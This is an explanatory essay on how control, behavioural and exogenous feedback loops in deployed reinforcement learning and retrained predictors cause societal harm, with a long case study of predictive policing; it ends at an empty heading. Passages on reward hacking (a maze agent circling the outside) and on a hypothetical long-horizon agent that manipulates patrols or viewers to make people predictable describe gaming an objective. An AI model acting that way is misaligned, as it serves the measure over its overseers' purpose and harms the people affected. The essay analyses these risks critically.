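# How control, behavioural and exogenous feedback create societal harms in deployed reinforcement learning systems

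## The three feedback loops of a reinforcement learning system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for what follows. Engineers use it, or have proposed it, for playing games, recommending videos, steering vehicles and balancing power grids. In supervised learning, the more common method, a developer fits a model to labelled examples, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted". The model then predicts the labels of new examples, and somebody else decides what to do with the predictions. A reinforcement learning system chooses the action itself. Each action changes the situation that supplies the next data, and those data shape later actions.

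That circle lets a program find good behaviour that no engineer could have written down, but it can also cause harm that nobody would find by checking the outputs one at a time. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) splits the circle into three loops. In control feedback, a fixed rule chooses each action from the current observation. In behavioural feedback, the results of past actions change the rule. In exogenous feedback, the wider world changes in response to the deployed system, in ways that fall outside what the designer specified. The white paper makes a policy argument from hypothetical examples and some well-known incidents, and it reports no experiments. Its framework is useful for deciding what to ask about a real system, so the loops need careful definitions.

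### Agent, environment and reward

A household thermostat illustrates the basic terms. The *agent* is the thermostat's control program. Its *environment* is the part of the world that the designer has specified for it to observe and act on, here the temperature of the house and a furnace that can be on or off. The *application domain* is the wider setting around the environment, including the people who live in the house, their other appliances and the electricity grid. The agent receives an observation (19 degrees), takes an *action* (turning the furnace on), and then receives another observation. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

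A *state* is a description of the environment that suffices for predicting what happens next. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, rests on the assumption that older history adds nothing once one knows the present state and action:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_0, \dots, s_t, a_0, \dots, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The thermostat example shows how easily this fails. A house at 19 degrees behaves differently if its walls are still warm than if it has stood empty for a week, so temperature alone isn't really a state. Designers often work around this by treating the last several observations together as the state. The probabilities on the right-hand side, which give the chance of each next state after each action, are the *dynamics* of the environment.

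The *reward* is a number that the designer attaches to each step. For the thermostat it could be minus the square of the gap between the room and the target, so that a perfect minute scores zero and a minute two degrees off scores minus four. An *episode* is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, such as one game of chess; for a thermostat, a day will do. The agent's task is to find the policy that earns the most in total, on average over the ways things might turn out. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, write the total, the discounted cumulative reward, as

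$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the *horizon* (how far ahead the agent counts the consequences of an action), and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it counts for about 90%. A thermostat with a low $\gamma$ would never light the furnace at five to have the kitchen warm at seven, because the payoff at seven would count for almost nothing at five. Shorten the horizon to a single step, let the reward be accuracy, and the same formula describes ordinary supervised learning.

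### The thermostat's three loops

Even an old-fashioned thermostat has control feedback. It switches the furnace on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The rule never changes, but the thermostat's behaviour responds to the temperature, so the furnace runs longer when a cold front arrives at night without anyone touching it. Cruise control does the same with a speedometer and an accelerator. Gilbert and colleagues point out that engineers don't usually call such systems reinforcement learning, because a specialist chose the numbers in the rule.

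Behavioural feedback begins when the program chooses its own rules. A learning thermostat stores its temperature records, works out how far the house strayed from the target, and adjusts how early it lights the furnace. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022), a Center for Human-Compatible AI blog post that restates the white paper's scheme, gives the example of a thermostat that adopts a more aggressive rule in winter. To improve, the program has to experiment, perhaps by lighting the furnace ten minutes earlier tonight and recording the result. A bad trial may leave somebody cold for an evening, but repeating the best rule so far yields no new knowledge. This is called the explore–exploit trade-off. The program's choices also partly determine its training data. A thermostat that has never let the house fall below 18 degrees, for example, has no records of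 how fast the house warms up from 12.

Now suppose the learned rule holds the house at a steady 22 degrees. The occupants stop wearing jumpers indoors. After a winter, 20 degrees feels cold to them, and they change how they leave windows and doors. Other appliances may draw more power in the warmer rooms. If the heating is electric and thousands of houses in the town have the same device, the size and timing of the load on the grid also change. This is exogenous feedback, and it is a loop because the occupants' new habits alter the temperature that the thermostat measures. None of this appears in the reward, so the thermostat can score close to zero error every night while the household's bills rise.

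The white paper sets the loops out in a table, to which the last column here adds the time scales from the blog post.

| Loop | Channel | Effect on the dynamics | Part of the specification | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Agent–environment | Reaction | Actions | Within an episode |
| Behavioural | Explore–exploit | Evaluation | Rewards | Across episodes |
| Exogenous | Environment–domain | Drift | States, observations | Slower change of the domain |

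Control feedback concerns the actions because it consists of choosing one. Behavioural feedback concerns the reward because the reward determines which past actions count as successes (Reward Reports renames its channel "policy–reward", which is clearer). Exogenous feedback concerns the observations because drift makes the quantities that the designer chose to observe less reliable. For example, temperature was a good stand-in for comfort when the designer wrote the specification, but a few winters later the same reading no longer means the same thing to the people in the room.

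For the thermostat, control feedback takes roughly seconds, behavioural feedback nights and exogenous feedback years. The length of a test therefore limits which loops it can detect. An engineer can check whether the furnace responds to the cold in one evening. She needs weeks of records to check whether the program learns sensible lessons, and years of records, probably of a different kind, to find out how it affects the household. These timescales are only a rule of thumb, and exogenous change can be very fast. Gilbert and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly caused a trillion-dollar market loss. Most of what went wrong lay outside the specification of any single algorithm.

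### What the designer chooses

All three feedback loops depend on a specification that someone wrote beforehand, and the white paper traces four risks to four choices made in writing it.

One choice is how far ahead the agent plans. With a very short horizon, a car that learns to avoid obstacles may brake hard just before each stop sign, which wears out the brakes and makes nearby drivers defensive. With a very long horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a congested junction miles ahead, which angers the people stuck behind it. The stated objective can be the same in both cases. The Center for Human-Compatible AI post observes that "minimise travel time" leads to different behaviour when the task is to keep in lane than when it is to cross a city, where the city may have to pay for signs, special lanes and tolling.

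Gilbert and colleagues link the horizon to the risk of "inappropriate flow" of information, an idea from Helen Nissenbaum's work on privacy. Information that is harmless in the setting where people gave it can do damage in another. Their driving example doesn't really show this risk, because hard braking doesn't leak information. They leave out the step that connects the two, which is that longer plans need more data about more of the world. A thermostat that plans for the next minute needs a thermometer, but one that plans for next week needs data on when the family will be out, which an insurer or a burglar could also use.

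Defining the reward brings the best-known of the four risks. Many tasks have sparse rewards: a robot that earns a point only on leaving a maze may wander for a very long time before it earns anything to learn from. So designers substitute something that gives a signal at every step. In the white paper's maze the substitute is

$$r(s_t, a_t) = -\lVert x_t - x_d \rVert^2$$

which is minus the squared distance between the agent's position $x_t$ and its destination $x_d$. The formula contains nothing about corridors, and an agent may collect the reward by walking around the outside of the maze. *Reward hacking* means gaining reward in a way that satisfies its definition but not its purpose. Whether the walk around the maze deserves the name depends on the purpose. If the designer wanted the robot at the far side, it has found a shortcut; if she wanted a robot that can solve mazes, she has trained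 nothing of the kind. Only the formula reached the agent, and the formula is the same in both cases.

Designers can look for this by ablation, removing terms from the reward one at a time and watching how the behaviour changes. This shows which term produces the behaviour. It can't show which reward is right, because several definitions can pass every technical check while reflecting different ideas of the job. In the white paper's example, someone training a robot to wash dishes might be designing a dishwasher or teaching a child to wash up. A dishwasher changes what the sink and worktop are for, whereas a child takes over the task without changing the kitchen.

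Designers also choose what to leave out. Training a car to predict who will step off the kerb by watching pedestrians' eyes is orders of magnitude harder than training it to keep a standard distance from everything. A designer may therefore build a car that relies only on distance at a four-way stop and ignores gazes, hand signals and horns. This shifts the burden of safety from the car's designers to pedestrians, an effect the Center for Human-Compatible AI post describes for a car whose sensors cover only the road surface.

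Gilbert and colleagues call the associated risk regulatory capture, the economists' term for an agency coming to serve the industry it oversees. Their argument depends on scale. A single car that ignores hand signals is a nuisance, but once a fleet dominates a city, what its sensors register effectively sets the rules of the road, and agencies have a reason to redesign the streets to match. They quote Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company drive.ai, who proposed that industry and government ask people to be "lawful and considerate" so that cars need not cope with rare human behaviour. They also recall how pedestrians lost the streets to the first motor cars, when jaywalking became the pedestrian's fault. This analogy makes the risk plausible but gives little indication of how likely capture is.

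The last choice is whether to train several agents together. When many learning cars share a road, each becomes part of every other car's environment. They may fit in with the existing traffic, or they may reorganise the flow to suit their own objective and leave everyone else to adapt. If most vehicles minimise transit time, the remaining human drivers may be crowded out. The white paper cites *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or systems aim at it. Transit time was a fair measure of good traffic while human drivers balanced speed against courtesy, but a fleet that optimises it can reduce transit time while making the road worse to use.

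The white paper's appendix gives a clearer illustration of Goodhart's law. A celebrity's face in a video's thumbnail may predict clicks quite well. Once a recommender relies on that pattern, makers of poor videos put celebrities in their thumbnails, and the face no longer predicts much. Reward hacking and Goodhart's law overlap, but this example shows why we need both terms. The measure stopped working because other people responded to it, not because the learner exploited a loophole.

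Joint training is also meant to help, because agents that learn to anticipate one another turn what would otherwise be exogenous feedback into behavioural feedback. The drawback, according to Gilbert and colleagues, is that such agents may respond to each other too quickly for a human regulator to step in.

The white paper pairs rewards with the behavioural loop, pruned information with the control loop, multiple agents with the exogenous loop, and the horizon with all three loops. I would not rely on these pairings, and the white paper does not fully rely on them either.

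They write that a hacked reward can set off exogenous feedback. They also classify regulatory capture as control feedback, but it changes the application domain, so by their own definition it belongs at least as much to the exogenous loop.

### Two ways to fail

The blog post derives two failures from the loops. Control feedback lets the agent select actions directly, which raises the problem of making each decision safe. Engineers usually address this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for harmful actions or states. For example, a robot loses points for applying an extremely large torque or for carrying a glass of water over sensitive equipment. The penalty helps only if the agent can estimate which actions lead to the harm, and the decisive action may come long before it. If a pipe freezes at four in the morning, the furnace may have needed lighting at midnight, when the temperature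 reading still looked fine. Deep neural networks make this worse because engineers find it hard to give numerical guarantees about the networks' behaviour.

Behavioural feedback makes a failure hard to trace. The system's future behaviour depends on the policy's current parameters, the stored data and the environment, and a change in any of them eventually changes the others. Suppose the bedrooms overheat in March. The engineer might blame last week's update to the rule, or the January records behind that update, which came from an unusually cold month. She might also blame the family's new habit of shutting the bedroom doors, which they took up because the rooms were too warm in February. She can reload the old parameters and records and run the program again, but she can't reset the family's behaviour to what it was before.

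The paper names no matching failure for exogenous feedback. It says that its risks don't fit simple categories, and that understanding them requires people from the application domain and sociology as well as machine learning.

### Where the line falls

Whether feedback counts as exogenous depends on what the designer included when specifying the environment. If the designer adds the price of electricity to the thermostat's observations and a fuel penalty to its reward, part of what was an outside effect becomes part of the environment. The loop then belongs in a different row of the table, even though nothing in the house has changed.

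A narrower specification can also make ordinary dynamics exogenous. A contextual bandit, a simpler method common in targeted advertising, chooses actions and learns from rewards but treats each new situation as unrelated to its earlier actions. In a video service built on one, a viewer's growing boredom with repeated topics is exogenous, though a fuller specification that included the viewing history in the state would treat it as ordinary dynamics. Gilbert and colleagues accept this in their appendix, writing that ignoring control feedback turns all of the environment's dynamics into exogenous feedback.

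In the Reward Reports paper, Gilbert and colleagues concede that if an agent could predict the outside effects, a designer could in principle bring them under control feedback or behavioural feedback, given rich enough observations and a long enough horizon. They doubt that anyone can do so in practice. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should keep learning, supports this doubt by pointing out that many deployed agents work in an environment whose complexity exceeds their capacity and resources.

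Theorists have meanwhile tried to write the world's response into the mathematics. In *performative* reinforcement learning, deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an environment $M(\pi)$ whose dynamics $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$ both depend on $\pi$. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates two goals for a learner in this setting. A performatively optimal policy earns the most after the world has responded to it. A performatively stable policy is only the best reply to the world it has already produced:

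$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{M(\pi)}(\pi')$$

where $V_{M(\pi)}(\pi')$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi'$ in that environment. Consider again the household that gave up its jumpers. For those people 22 degrees may well be the best setting, so the policy is stable. If the reward charges for fuel, a policy that had kept the house at 19 and the jumpers on might have earned more. Repeated retraining aims at the stable policy, and can settle there without ever finding the better one.

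Even stability is hard to guarantee. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies a learner that draws at random from a mixture of policies in an environment that may respond in any way, including abruptly. The learner can always approach a local form of stability, which weighs alternatives by the states that the deployed policy already visits, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Global stability, which tests the mixture against every alternative policy, is not always achievable. Mandal constructs a case in which every mixture falls short by a fixed amount.

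Even if deployment can shift the transition probabilities only within a range $\epsilon_P$, a learner that observes only sampled runs cannot guarantee a gap smaller than the order of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. This lower bound is zero when $\gamma$ is zero and only the immediate reward counts, and it rises with $\gamma$. Part of the rise reflects the larger total reward available, but a shortfall of order $\gamma\epsilon_P$ remains after adjusting for that. A designer would need a long horizon to absorb outside effects, but a longer horizon weakens this guarantee.

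An effect can lie outside a specification in two respects: the agent may have no model of how it comes about, and the reward may not account for it. A successful performative model addresses only the first, and the designer must still decide how the reward treats the effect. Modelling an outside effect without accounting for it in the reward can turn a side effect into a means of increasing reward. For example, a thermostat program that could predict how people dress, but whose reward counted only the distance from the target, could learn to accustom the household to whatever temperature is easiest to hold. Gilbert and colleagues make a related point about contextual bandits, which cannot plan changes to their surroundings and therefore cannot plan manipulation over longer periods.

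The distinction survives this concession because a running system has only one specification at a time, and that specification determines what lies outside it. The distinction also helps an investigator decide where to look. If the operator neither observes an effect nor rewards or penalises it, the operator's performance figures will look healthy regardless of that effect, and the evidence will be with others, such as the grid company or the people paying the bills. The proposed remedy is a regularly updated document called a Reward Report, in which designers write down what they left out of the specification.

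The exogenous category is coarse, however. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of feedback by what a decision changes. A lending decision can change a borrower's real creditworthiness, or only their credit score; it can also change whether the borrower repays, who applies for loans next time, and the data for the next model. The effect on the next model's data is close to behavioural feedback. Most of the others would count as exogenous, although it matters to the bank whether a borrower has become more reliable or has only learned to raise their score.

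Systems labelled "reinforcement learning" also differ in which feedback loops they have. In offline reinforcement learning, developers train a policy on a fixed batch of data before deploying it, so the policy has no behavioural loop with the live environment. Gilbert and colleagues expect such a policy to be less prone to reward hacking but more exposed to drift, because it cannot learn from changes in its environment. A supervised model also has no behavioural loop when first deployed, but it gains one once its owners retrain it on records that its own predictions helped to create.

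## Predictive policing: a supervised model retrained on its own results

The best-studied case of such retraining is PredPol, a program that divides a city into small squares and forecasts how many crimes the police will record in each. EFF, a digital rights group, counted around 38 cities using it in 2021. Officers patrol the squares with the highest forecasts and the incidents they record go into the crime database, which the program uses to fit its next forecasts. PredPol uses ordinary supervised learning to forecast future counts from past ones. It has no reward and does not explore, so it isn't reinforcement learning. If the same feedback loops still appear, the loops alone can't distinguish the two methods.

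The forecast borrows from seismology. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely, and PredPol's designers assumed that crimes cluster in the same way. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast rate of crime in square $r$ at time $t$ as

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the square's background rate, the $t_i$ are the times of past incidents there, $\theta$ is the size of the aftershock effect and $\omega$ is the speed at which it fades. Race appears nowhere in the formula. According to The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, the company claimed that this "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations". But the sum runs over recorded incidents, and the police record only some of the crimes that people commit.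 Ensign and colleagues separate *reported* incidents, which residents phone in, from *discovered* incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Discovered incidents depend directly on where the program sent the officers.

Control feedback occurs even with $\mu_r$, $\theta$ and $\omega$ fixed, because each new record raises the next day's forecast for its square. Refitting the three parameters to the new records is behavioural feedback. Exogenous feedback occurs if residents then change how readily they call the police, or burglars move to another street.

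### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, with equal crime. For historical reasons, the police hold 60 records from North and 40 from South. One patrol goes out each day and adds one record for the district it visits.

If the patrol always goes to the district with more records, it goes to North every day. After 100 days, North has 160 of the 200 records, or 80%, and South still has 40. No record contradicts the forecast because nobody patrols South.

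A more cautious department might choose where to patrol at random each day, with probabilities proportional to the records. North then gets 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60 of the next 100 records, which brings its total to 120 out of 200. Its expected share stays at 60%, even after ten thousand days. The error doesn't grow on average, but collecting more data doesn't bring the expected share any closer to the correct 50%.

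Ensign and colleagues prove the general result with a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability. The urn holds balls of two colours, one for each district. Each day somebody draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer visits the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. When the districts have equal crime rates, North's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is about 5 points, so North's share usually ends up close to where it started. The crime rate affects only how fast the share settles.

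When the rates differ, even slightly, the outcome is worse. Let the chance of finding a crime be 11% in North and 10% in South, and let $x$ be North's share of the patrols. North's expected share of the new records is

$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x + 0.10(1-x)}$$

which is larger than $x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Starting from an even split, it comes to 52.4%, which happens to be North's true share of crime. The urn doesn't stop there. A 52.4% share of patrols brings in more than 52.4% of the next records, and with probability 1 the process ends by sending every patrol to North. Ensign and colleagues count this as failure because they take the goal to be police in proportion to crime. That goal is debatable, but few people would defend giving South no patrols over a difference of one percentage point.

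### Oakland's drug records

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested the idea by running PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crimes to find which squares it would have flagged each day. For comparison, the paper estimated how many drug users lived in each part of the city by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) reports that the estimated users were spread across the city, while the police records clustered around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. The algorithm's choices closely matched the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although an American Mathematical Society column notes that estimated drug use was slightly higher among white people.

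That disparity can arise without feedback, because even a single forecast from lopsided records will be lopsided. Lum and Isaac reran the simulation to isolate the effect of feedback, adding a 20% chance that police would discover further crimes in a targeted square. The predicted odds of crime in those squares, relative to the rest of the city, rose well above those in the original run.

Oakland police did not patrol using these forecasts. Critics objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests, and doesn't forecast drug crime. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum and Isaac worked, replies that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents without an arrest. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey offered an independent check. Critics also noted that people don't always take drugs at home. The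 FAQ replies that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that the feedback result would hold even if the estimates of where users live were wrong. Isaac adds that a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the software's predictions in emails from 2012 and 2013.

Lum and Isaac's choice of drug crime still matters more than these replies suggest, because the feedback loop should be unusually strong for it. Burglary victims have reason to call the police, whereas drug possession mostly comes to light when an officer finds it.

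Ensign and colleagues reran the Oakland case in their urn model, with and without incidents reported by residents. The area with the most drug incidents started with 609 records and a randomly chosen area with 7, yet the health survey implied fairly similar rates of daily drug use, 3.69 incidents against 2.36. By those rates, the first area should get 61% of the patrols. When the model used only incidents discovered by police, the simulation converged on sending every patrol there. When reported and discovered incidents were weighted equally, the area's share stayed below 100% but was still too high, at about 66% by the paper's formula. Reports from residents therefore reduce the error a great deal, provided they track crime.

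### A correction, and what it needs

The proposed repair is for the department to discard some discovered incidents before retraining, with a larger share discarded from districts that patrols were more likely to visit. In the North and South example, with patrols in proportion to the records, North gets 60 patrols in 100 days and the department keeps 40% of what they find, which is 24 records. South gets 40 patrols and the department keeps 60%, which is also 24. The totals become roughly 84 and 64, so North's share falls to 57% and keeps falling towards the true 50%. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

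The repair changes only the data going into the program, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The repaired forecasts were still noisy but hovered around the correct rates, whereas the unrepaired ones swung widely from run to run.

The repair discards about half of the discovered records in this example. It also works only if patrols are partly random. If officers always go to North because it has more records, its probability of a visit is 1, and the rule discards everything they find there. No reweighting can recover what is happening in a district that nobody visits. The repair therefore needs some exploration, which reinforcement learning includes by design but a police department has to add.

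Ensign and colleagues also assume that both kinds of incident track true crime, and they warn that the correction might fail otherwise. Isaac collects evidence that the police affect how often people report crime. In 26 large American cities, a 10% rise in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which households reported larcenies. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A model trained only on calls from the public is therefore still subject to feedback, because the police department's conduct affects who calls.

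### Evidence from real patrols

A randomised trial in Los Angeles complicates the simulations' findings. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from a trial that the city's police ran in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether they got the map made by PredPol's algorithm or the one made by a police analyst, and they were not told which it was.

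Over 510 test days, the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of map. Total arrests did not rise in any division on algorithm days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled under the algorithm, but its boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar under the algorithm and the analyst in North Hollywood (5.6% and 7.0%) and Southwest (10.7% and 10.3%), but lower under the algorithm in Foothill (8.5%, compared with 14.9% under the analyst).

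This is evidence against the idea that the software made arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did, but it is only weak evidence about the feedback loop. Officers used both kinds of map in the same divisions, on randomly chosen days, so any distortion that built up in the records could affect both. No division took part for longer than 239 days. The human analysts may have had the same biases, and Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether arrests in general were biased. They also lacked data on stops and searches. Brantingham and Mohler were among PredPol's founders.

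The trial used different inputs from the Oakland study: burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report. Brantingham and colleagues argue that a loop in such data would draw police towards places where people are asking for them, and that pessimism might be justified for forecasts built on arrests or discretionary offences. Deterrence could also reverse the loop. If a patrol prevents a burglary, the square has one fewer report, its forecast falls, and the next patrol goes elsewhere. The urn model doesn't include deterrence, because its patrols only find crimes.

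It is uncertain how much crime the patrols prevented. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews crime programmes, reports a statistically significant 7.4% fall in crime compared with the analysts' patrols. But Brantingham and colleagues report that, at average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm and 3.5% with the analysts, and that the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

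*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. The finding does not establish whether retraining had increased this disparity. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes later reported to the police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate under half a percent. All the forecasts were for places the police had not patrolled, so patrols could neither prevent the forecast crimes nor discover them. However, a low success rate is to be expected for small areas and short periods, and comparing it with the rate for a simple alternative forecast would make it more informative.

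PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. EFF has criticised its merger with SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot detector and had already acquired HunchLab, a competing crime predictor. SoundThinking's *PlateRanger and CrimeTracer Integration* page advertises ResourceRouter with videos in which police in South Bend and Worcester credit it with successes on patrol.

### When the data depend on the model

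Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its mathematics. The previous section described the reinforcement learning version, and the supervised version is simpler. Let $\phi$ stand for a model's parameters, $\ell(z;\phi)$ for its error on a data point $z$, and $D(\phi)$ for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The performative risk is the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

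$$PR(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big]$$

As before, a performatively optimal model makes this as small as possible, while a stable one, $\phi_S$, is only the best fit to its own data:

$$\phi_S \in \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\phi_S)}\big[\ell(z;\phi)\big]$$

In an invented example, a program forecasts the chance $\phi$ that police will record an incident on a certain block today. A higher forecast brings more officers, so the true chance of a record is $0.2 + 0.4\phi$. If the first forecast is 50%, police record incidents on 40% of days, and the retrained model forecasts 40%. The recorded rate then falls to 36%, then 34.4%, and with further retraining approaches the stable point of one third, where the forecast equals the recorded rate. The average squared error there is $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}$, or about 0.222.

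A forecast of zero does better. It brings no extra officers, incidents turn up on 20% of days, and the average squared error is 0.2. The performatively optimal forecast is therefore plainly wrong, and it has the lowest error because it makes the block more predictable. Gilbert and colleagues warn that success in performative prediction amounts to making a population predictable, which may not be what anyone wanted from the system.

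Retraining converges in this example because each change in the forecast moves the data by only 0.4 as much. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues generalises this. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the data shift per unit change in the parameters, $c$ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the data and the parameters. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

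$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{\beta}$$

For squared error in this example, $c$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. North and South are on the boundary, at $\varepsilon = 1$, because with equal crime and patrols in proportion to the records, a change in North's share of patrols changes its share of the new records by the same amount. Every starting share is therefore stable, and retraining does not move North's share from 60% back to 50%.

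### A fairness rule, one step later

An attempt to be fair can also fail if it ignores the later effects of a model's decisions. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018) studies a lender whose decisions change borrowers' credit scores, which rise when borrowers repay and fall when they default. It shows that a fairness rule, such as equal approval rates for two groups, can lower the average score of the group it was meant to help.

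Suppose, for illustration, that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan to somebody with a 70% chance of repaying changes their score by $0.7 \times 50 - 0.3 \times 100 = +5$ points on average. At a 60% chance, the expected change is $-10$. A cautious bank that lends only above 80% leaves out many people who would have gained. If a rule makes it lend to the disadvantaged group down to 70%, the extra borrowers gain on average. If equal approval rates require lending down to 60%, the borrowers least likely to repay lose on average, and if there are enough of them, the group's mean score falls. On the day of the decision, both versions of the rule look equally successful, and the looser one looks more generous.

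The analysis looks one step ahead and measures welfare by credit score, so it leaves out any good the loan did in the meantime. It shows that an auditor who compares approval rates can't tell a helpful fairness rule from a harmful one without knowing how the borrowers fared, but it doesn't show that such rules usually do harm.

### Two ways to sort the loops

Lending and policing involve different kinds of feedback, and Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases in Automated Decision-Making Systems*, sort them by the part of the system that a decision alters. Their five kinds, which the loan example in the previous section illustrated, cover the cases in the 24 papers they reviewed:

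- In a *sampling* loop, the decision changes who turns up next time. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers drives them away, and later training data then come mostly from native speakers.
- In an *individual* loop, it changes what the person is really like, as when recommended news shifts a reader's opinions.
- In a *feature* loop, it changes only what the system can measure about the person, such as a credit score.
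- In an *outcome* loop, it changes the result before anyone observes it. A lender who charges a risky borrower more interest makes default more likely.
- In an *ML model* loop, it determines which cases enter the data for the next model.

Pagan and colleagues put predictive policing in the last group because the police register crime only in neighbourhoods they patrol. Deterrence would add an outcome loop, and residents who stop calling the police would arguably add a sampling loop. These loops can run at the same time and in opposite directions. Pagan and colleagues stress that feedback can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it.

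They also point out that retraining alone doesn't create a feedback loop. If new cases reach the database regardless of what the system decided, the model learns from past data but gets no feedback from its own decisions. For example, a predictor retrained on burglary calls would have no feedback loop if patrols affected neither the burglaries nor the calls.

The white paper instead classifies feedback by whether the designer's specification covers it. The five loops are more useful for finding out how a harm arose, because each points to something an investigator could measure, but unlike the white paper's categories, they don't record what the designers took into account.

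### Which methods model which loops

Gilbert and colleagues' appendix compares learning methods by the feedback that each one represents. The table adds an invented policing version of each.

| Method | Control feedback | Behavioural feedback | Policing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, fitted once | No | No | Forecast crime from a fixed archive |
| Online learning | No | Weak and one-way | Update the forecast as each day's reports arrive |
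| Active learning | No | Yes, to improve accuracy | Send patrols where records would teach most |
| Contextual bandit | No | Yes, to raise reward | Send patrols where they find most, with occasional trials elsewhere |
| Retraining under performative prediction | Yes, with immediate effect | Yes | Allow for the effect of a forecast on the next records |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | No | Learn a patrol plan from old logs |
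| Online reinforcement learning | Yes, over a long horizon | Yes | Learn a patrol plan by trying it out |

The table's entry for performative prediction depends on treating each new set of parameters as an action and the population's response as the next state. A police department that refits PredPol every night models neither the action nor the response. PredPol's designers formulated a supervised learning problem, and officers then deployed the model in a way that closes the feedback loops. A deployed system can therefore have feedback that its developer's mathematics leaves out, and the table describes only the mathematics.

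The white paper acknowledges the obvious objection to treating reinforcement learning as a special danger, which is that supervised models retrained on fresh data can also show both behavioural and exogenous feedback. It gives two reasons for singling out reinforcement learning anyway.

One reason is that practitioners use reinforcement learning as a model for automating the human steps in existing systems. Gilbert and colleagues call a firm's strategic deployment of ordinary models "human-driven RL". PredPol fits this description well: the software forecasts, a commander allocates patrols, and the next forecast depends on what the patrols found. But accepting this reason means conceding most of the objection. If retrained predictors behave like reinforcement learning with people in the middle, the three feedback loops are a way of examining any model that acts repeatedly on the world, whatever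 its method.

The other reason is more convincing. Reinforcement learning puts behavioural feedback into the objective, and an agent with a long horizon can choose an action for its effect on later states. An agent that chooses patrols and earns reward for accurate forecasts over a year could learn to keep officers away from the block in the earlier example, because a block with few records is easier to predict. Similarly, an agent in a video service could learn to change the viewers to make them more predictable. Nightly refitting can't produce that strategy, since each refit takes the existing records as given.

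Planning can also help people in areas that a retrained predictor would leave under-patrolled. An agent with a suitable reward could send a few patrols to South now, even if they found fewer incidents than they would elsewhere, because their records would improve its choices for the rest of the year. PredPol doesn't account for the information a patrol could provide, so a department that uses such software has to decide for itself how often to patrol areas where little crime is predicted.

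## Thermostats and learned cruise control: control feedback in physical systems

In the policing example, refitting the forecast kept the error going. A heating or driving controller can harm other people without any refitting if enough copies of one fixed rule act at once. Many smart thermostats, for example, turn the heating down at night to save money and turn it up again before the household wakes.

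### A thousand heaters at six in the morning

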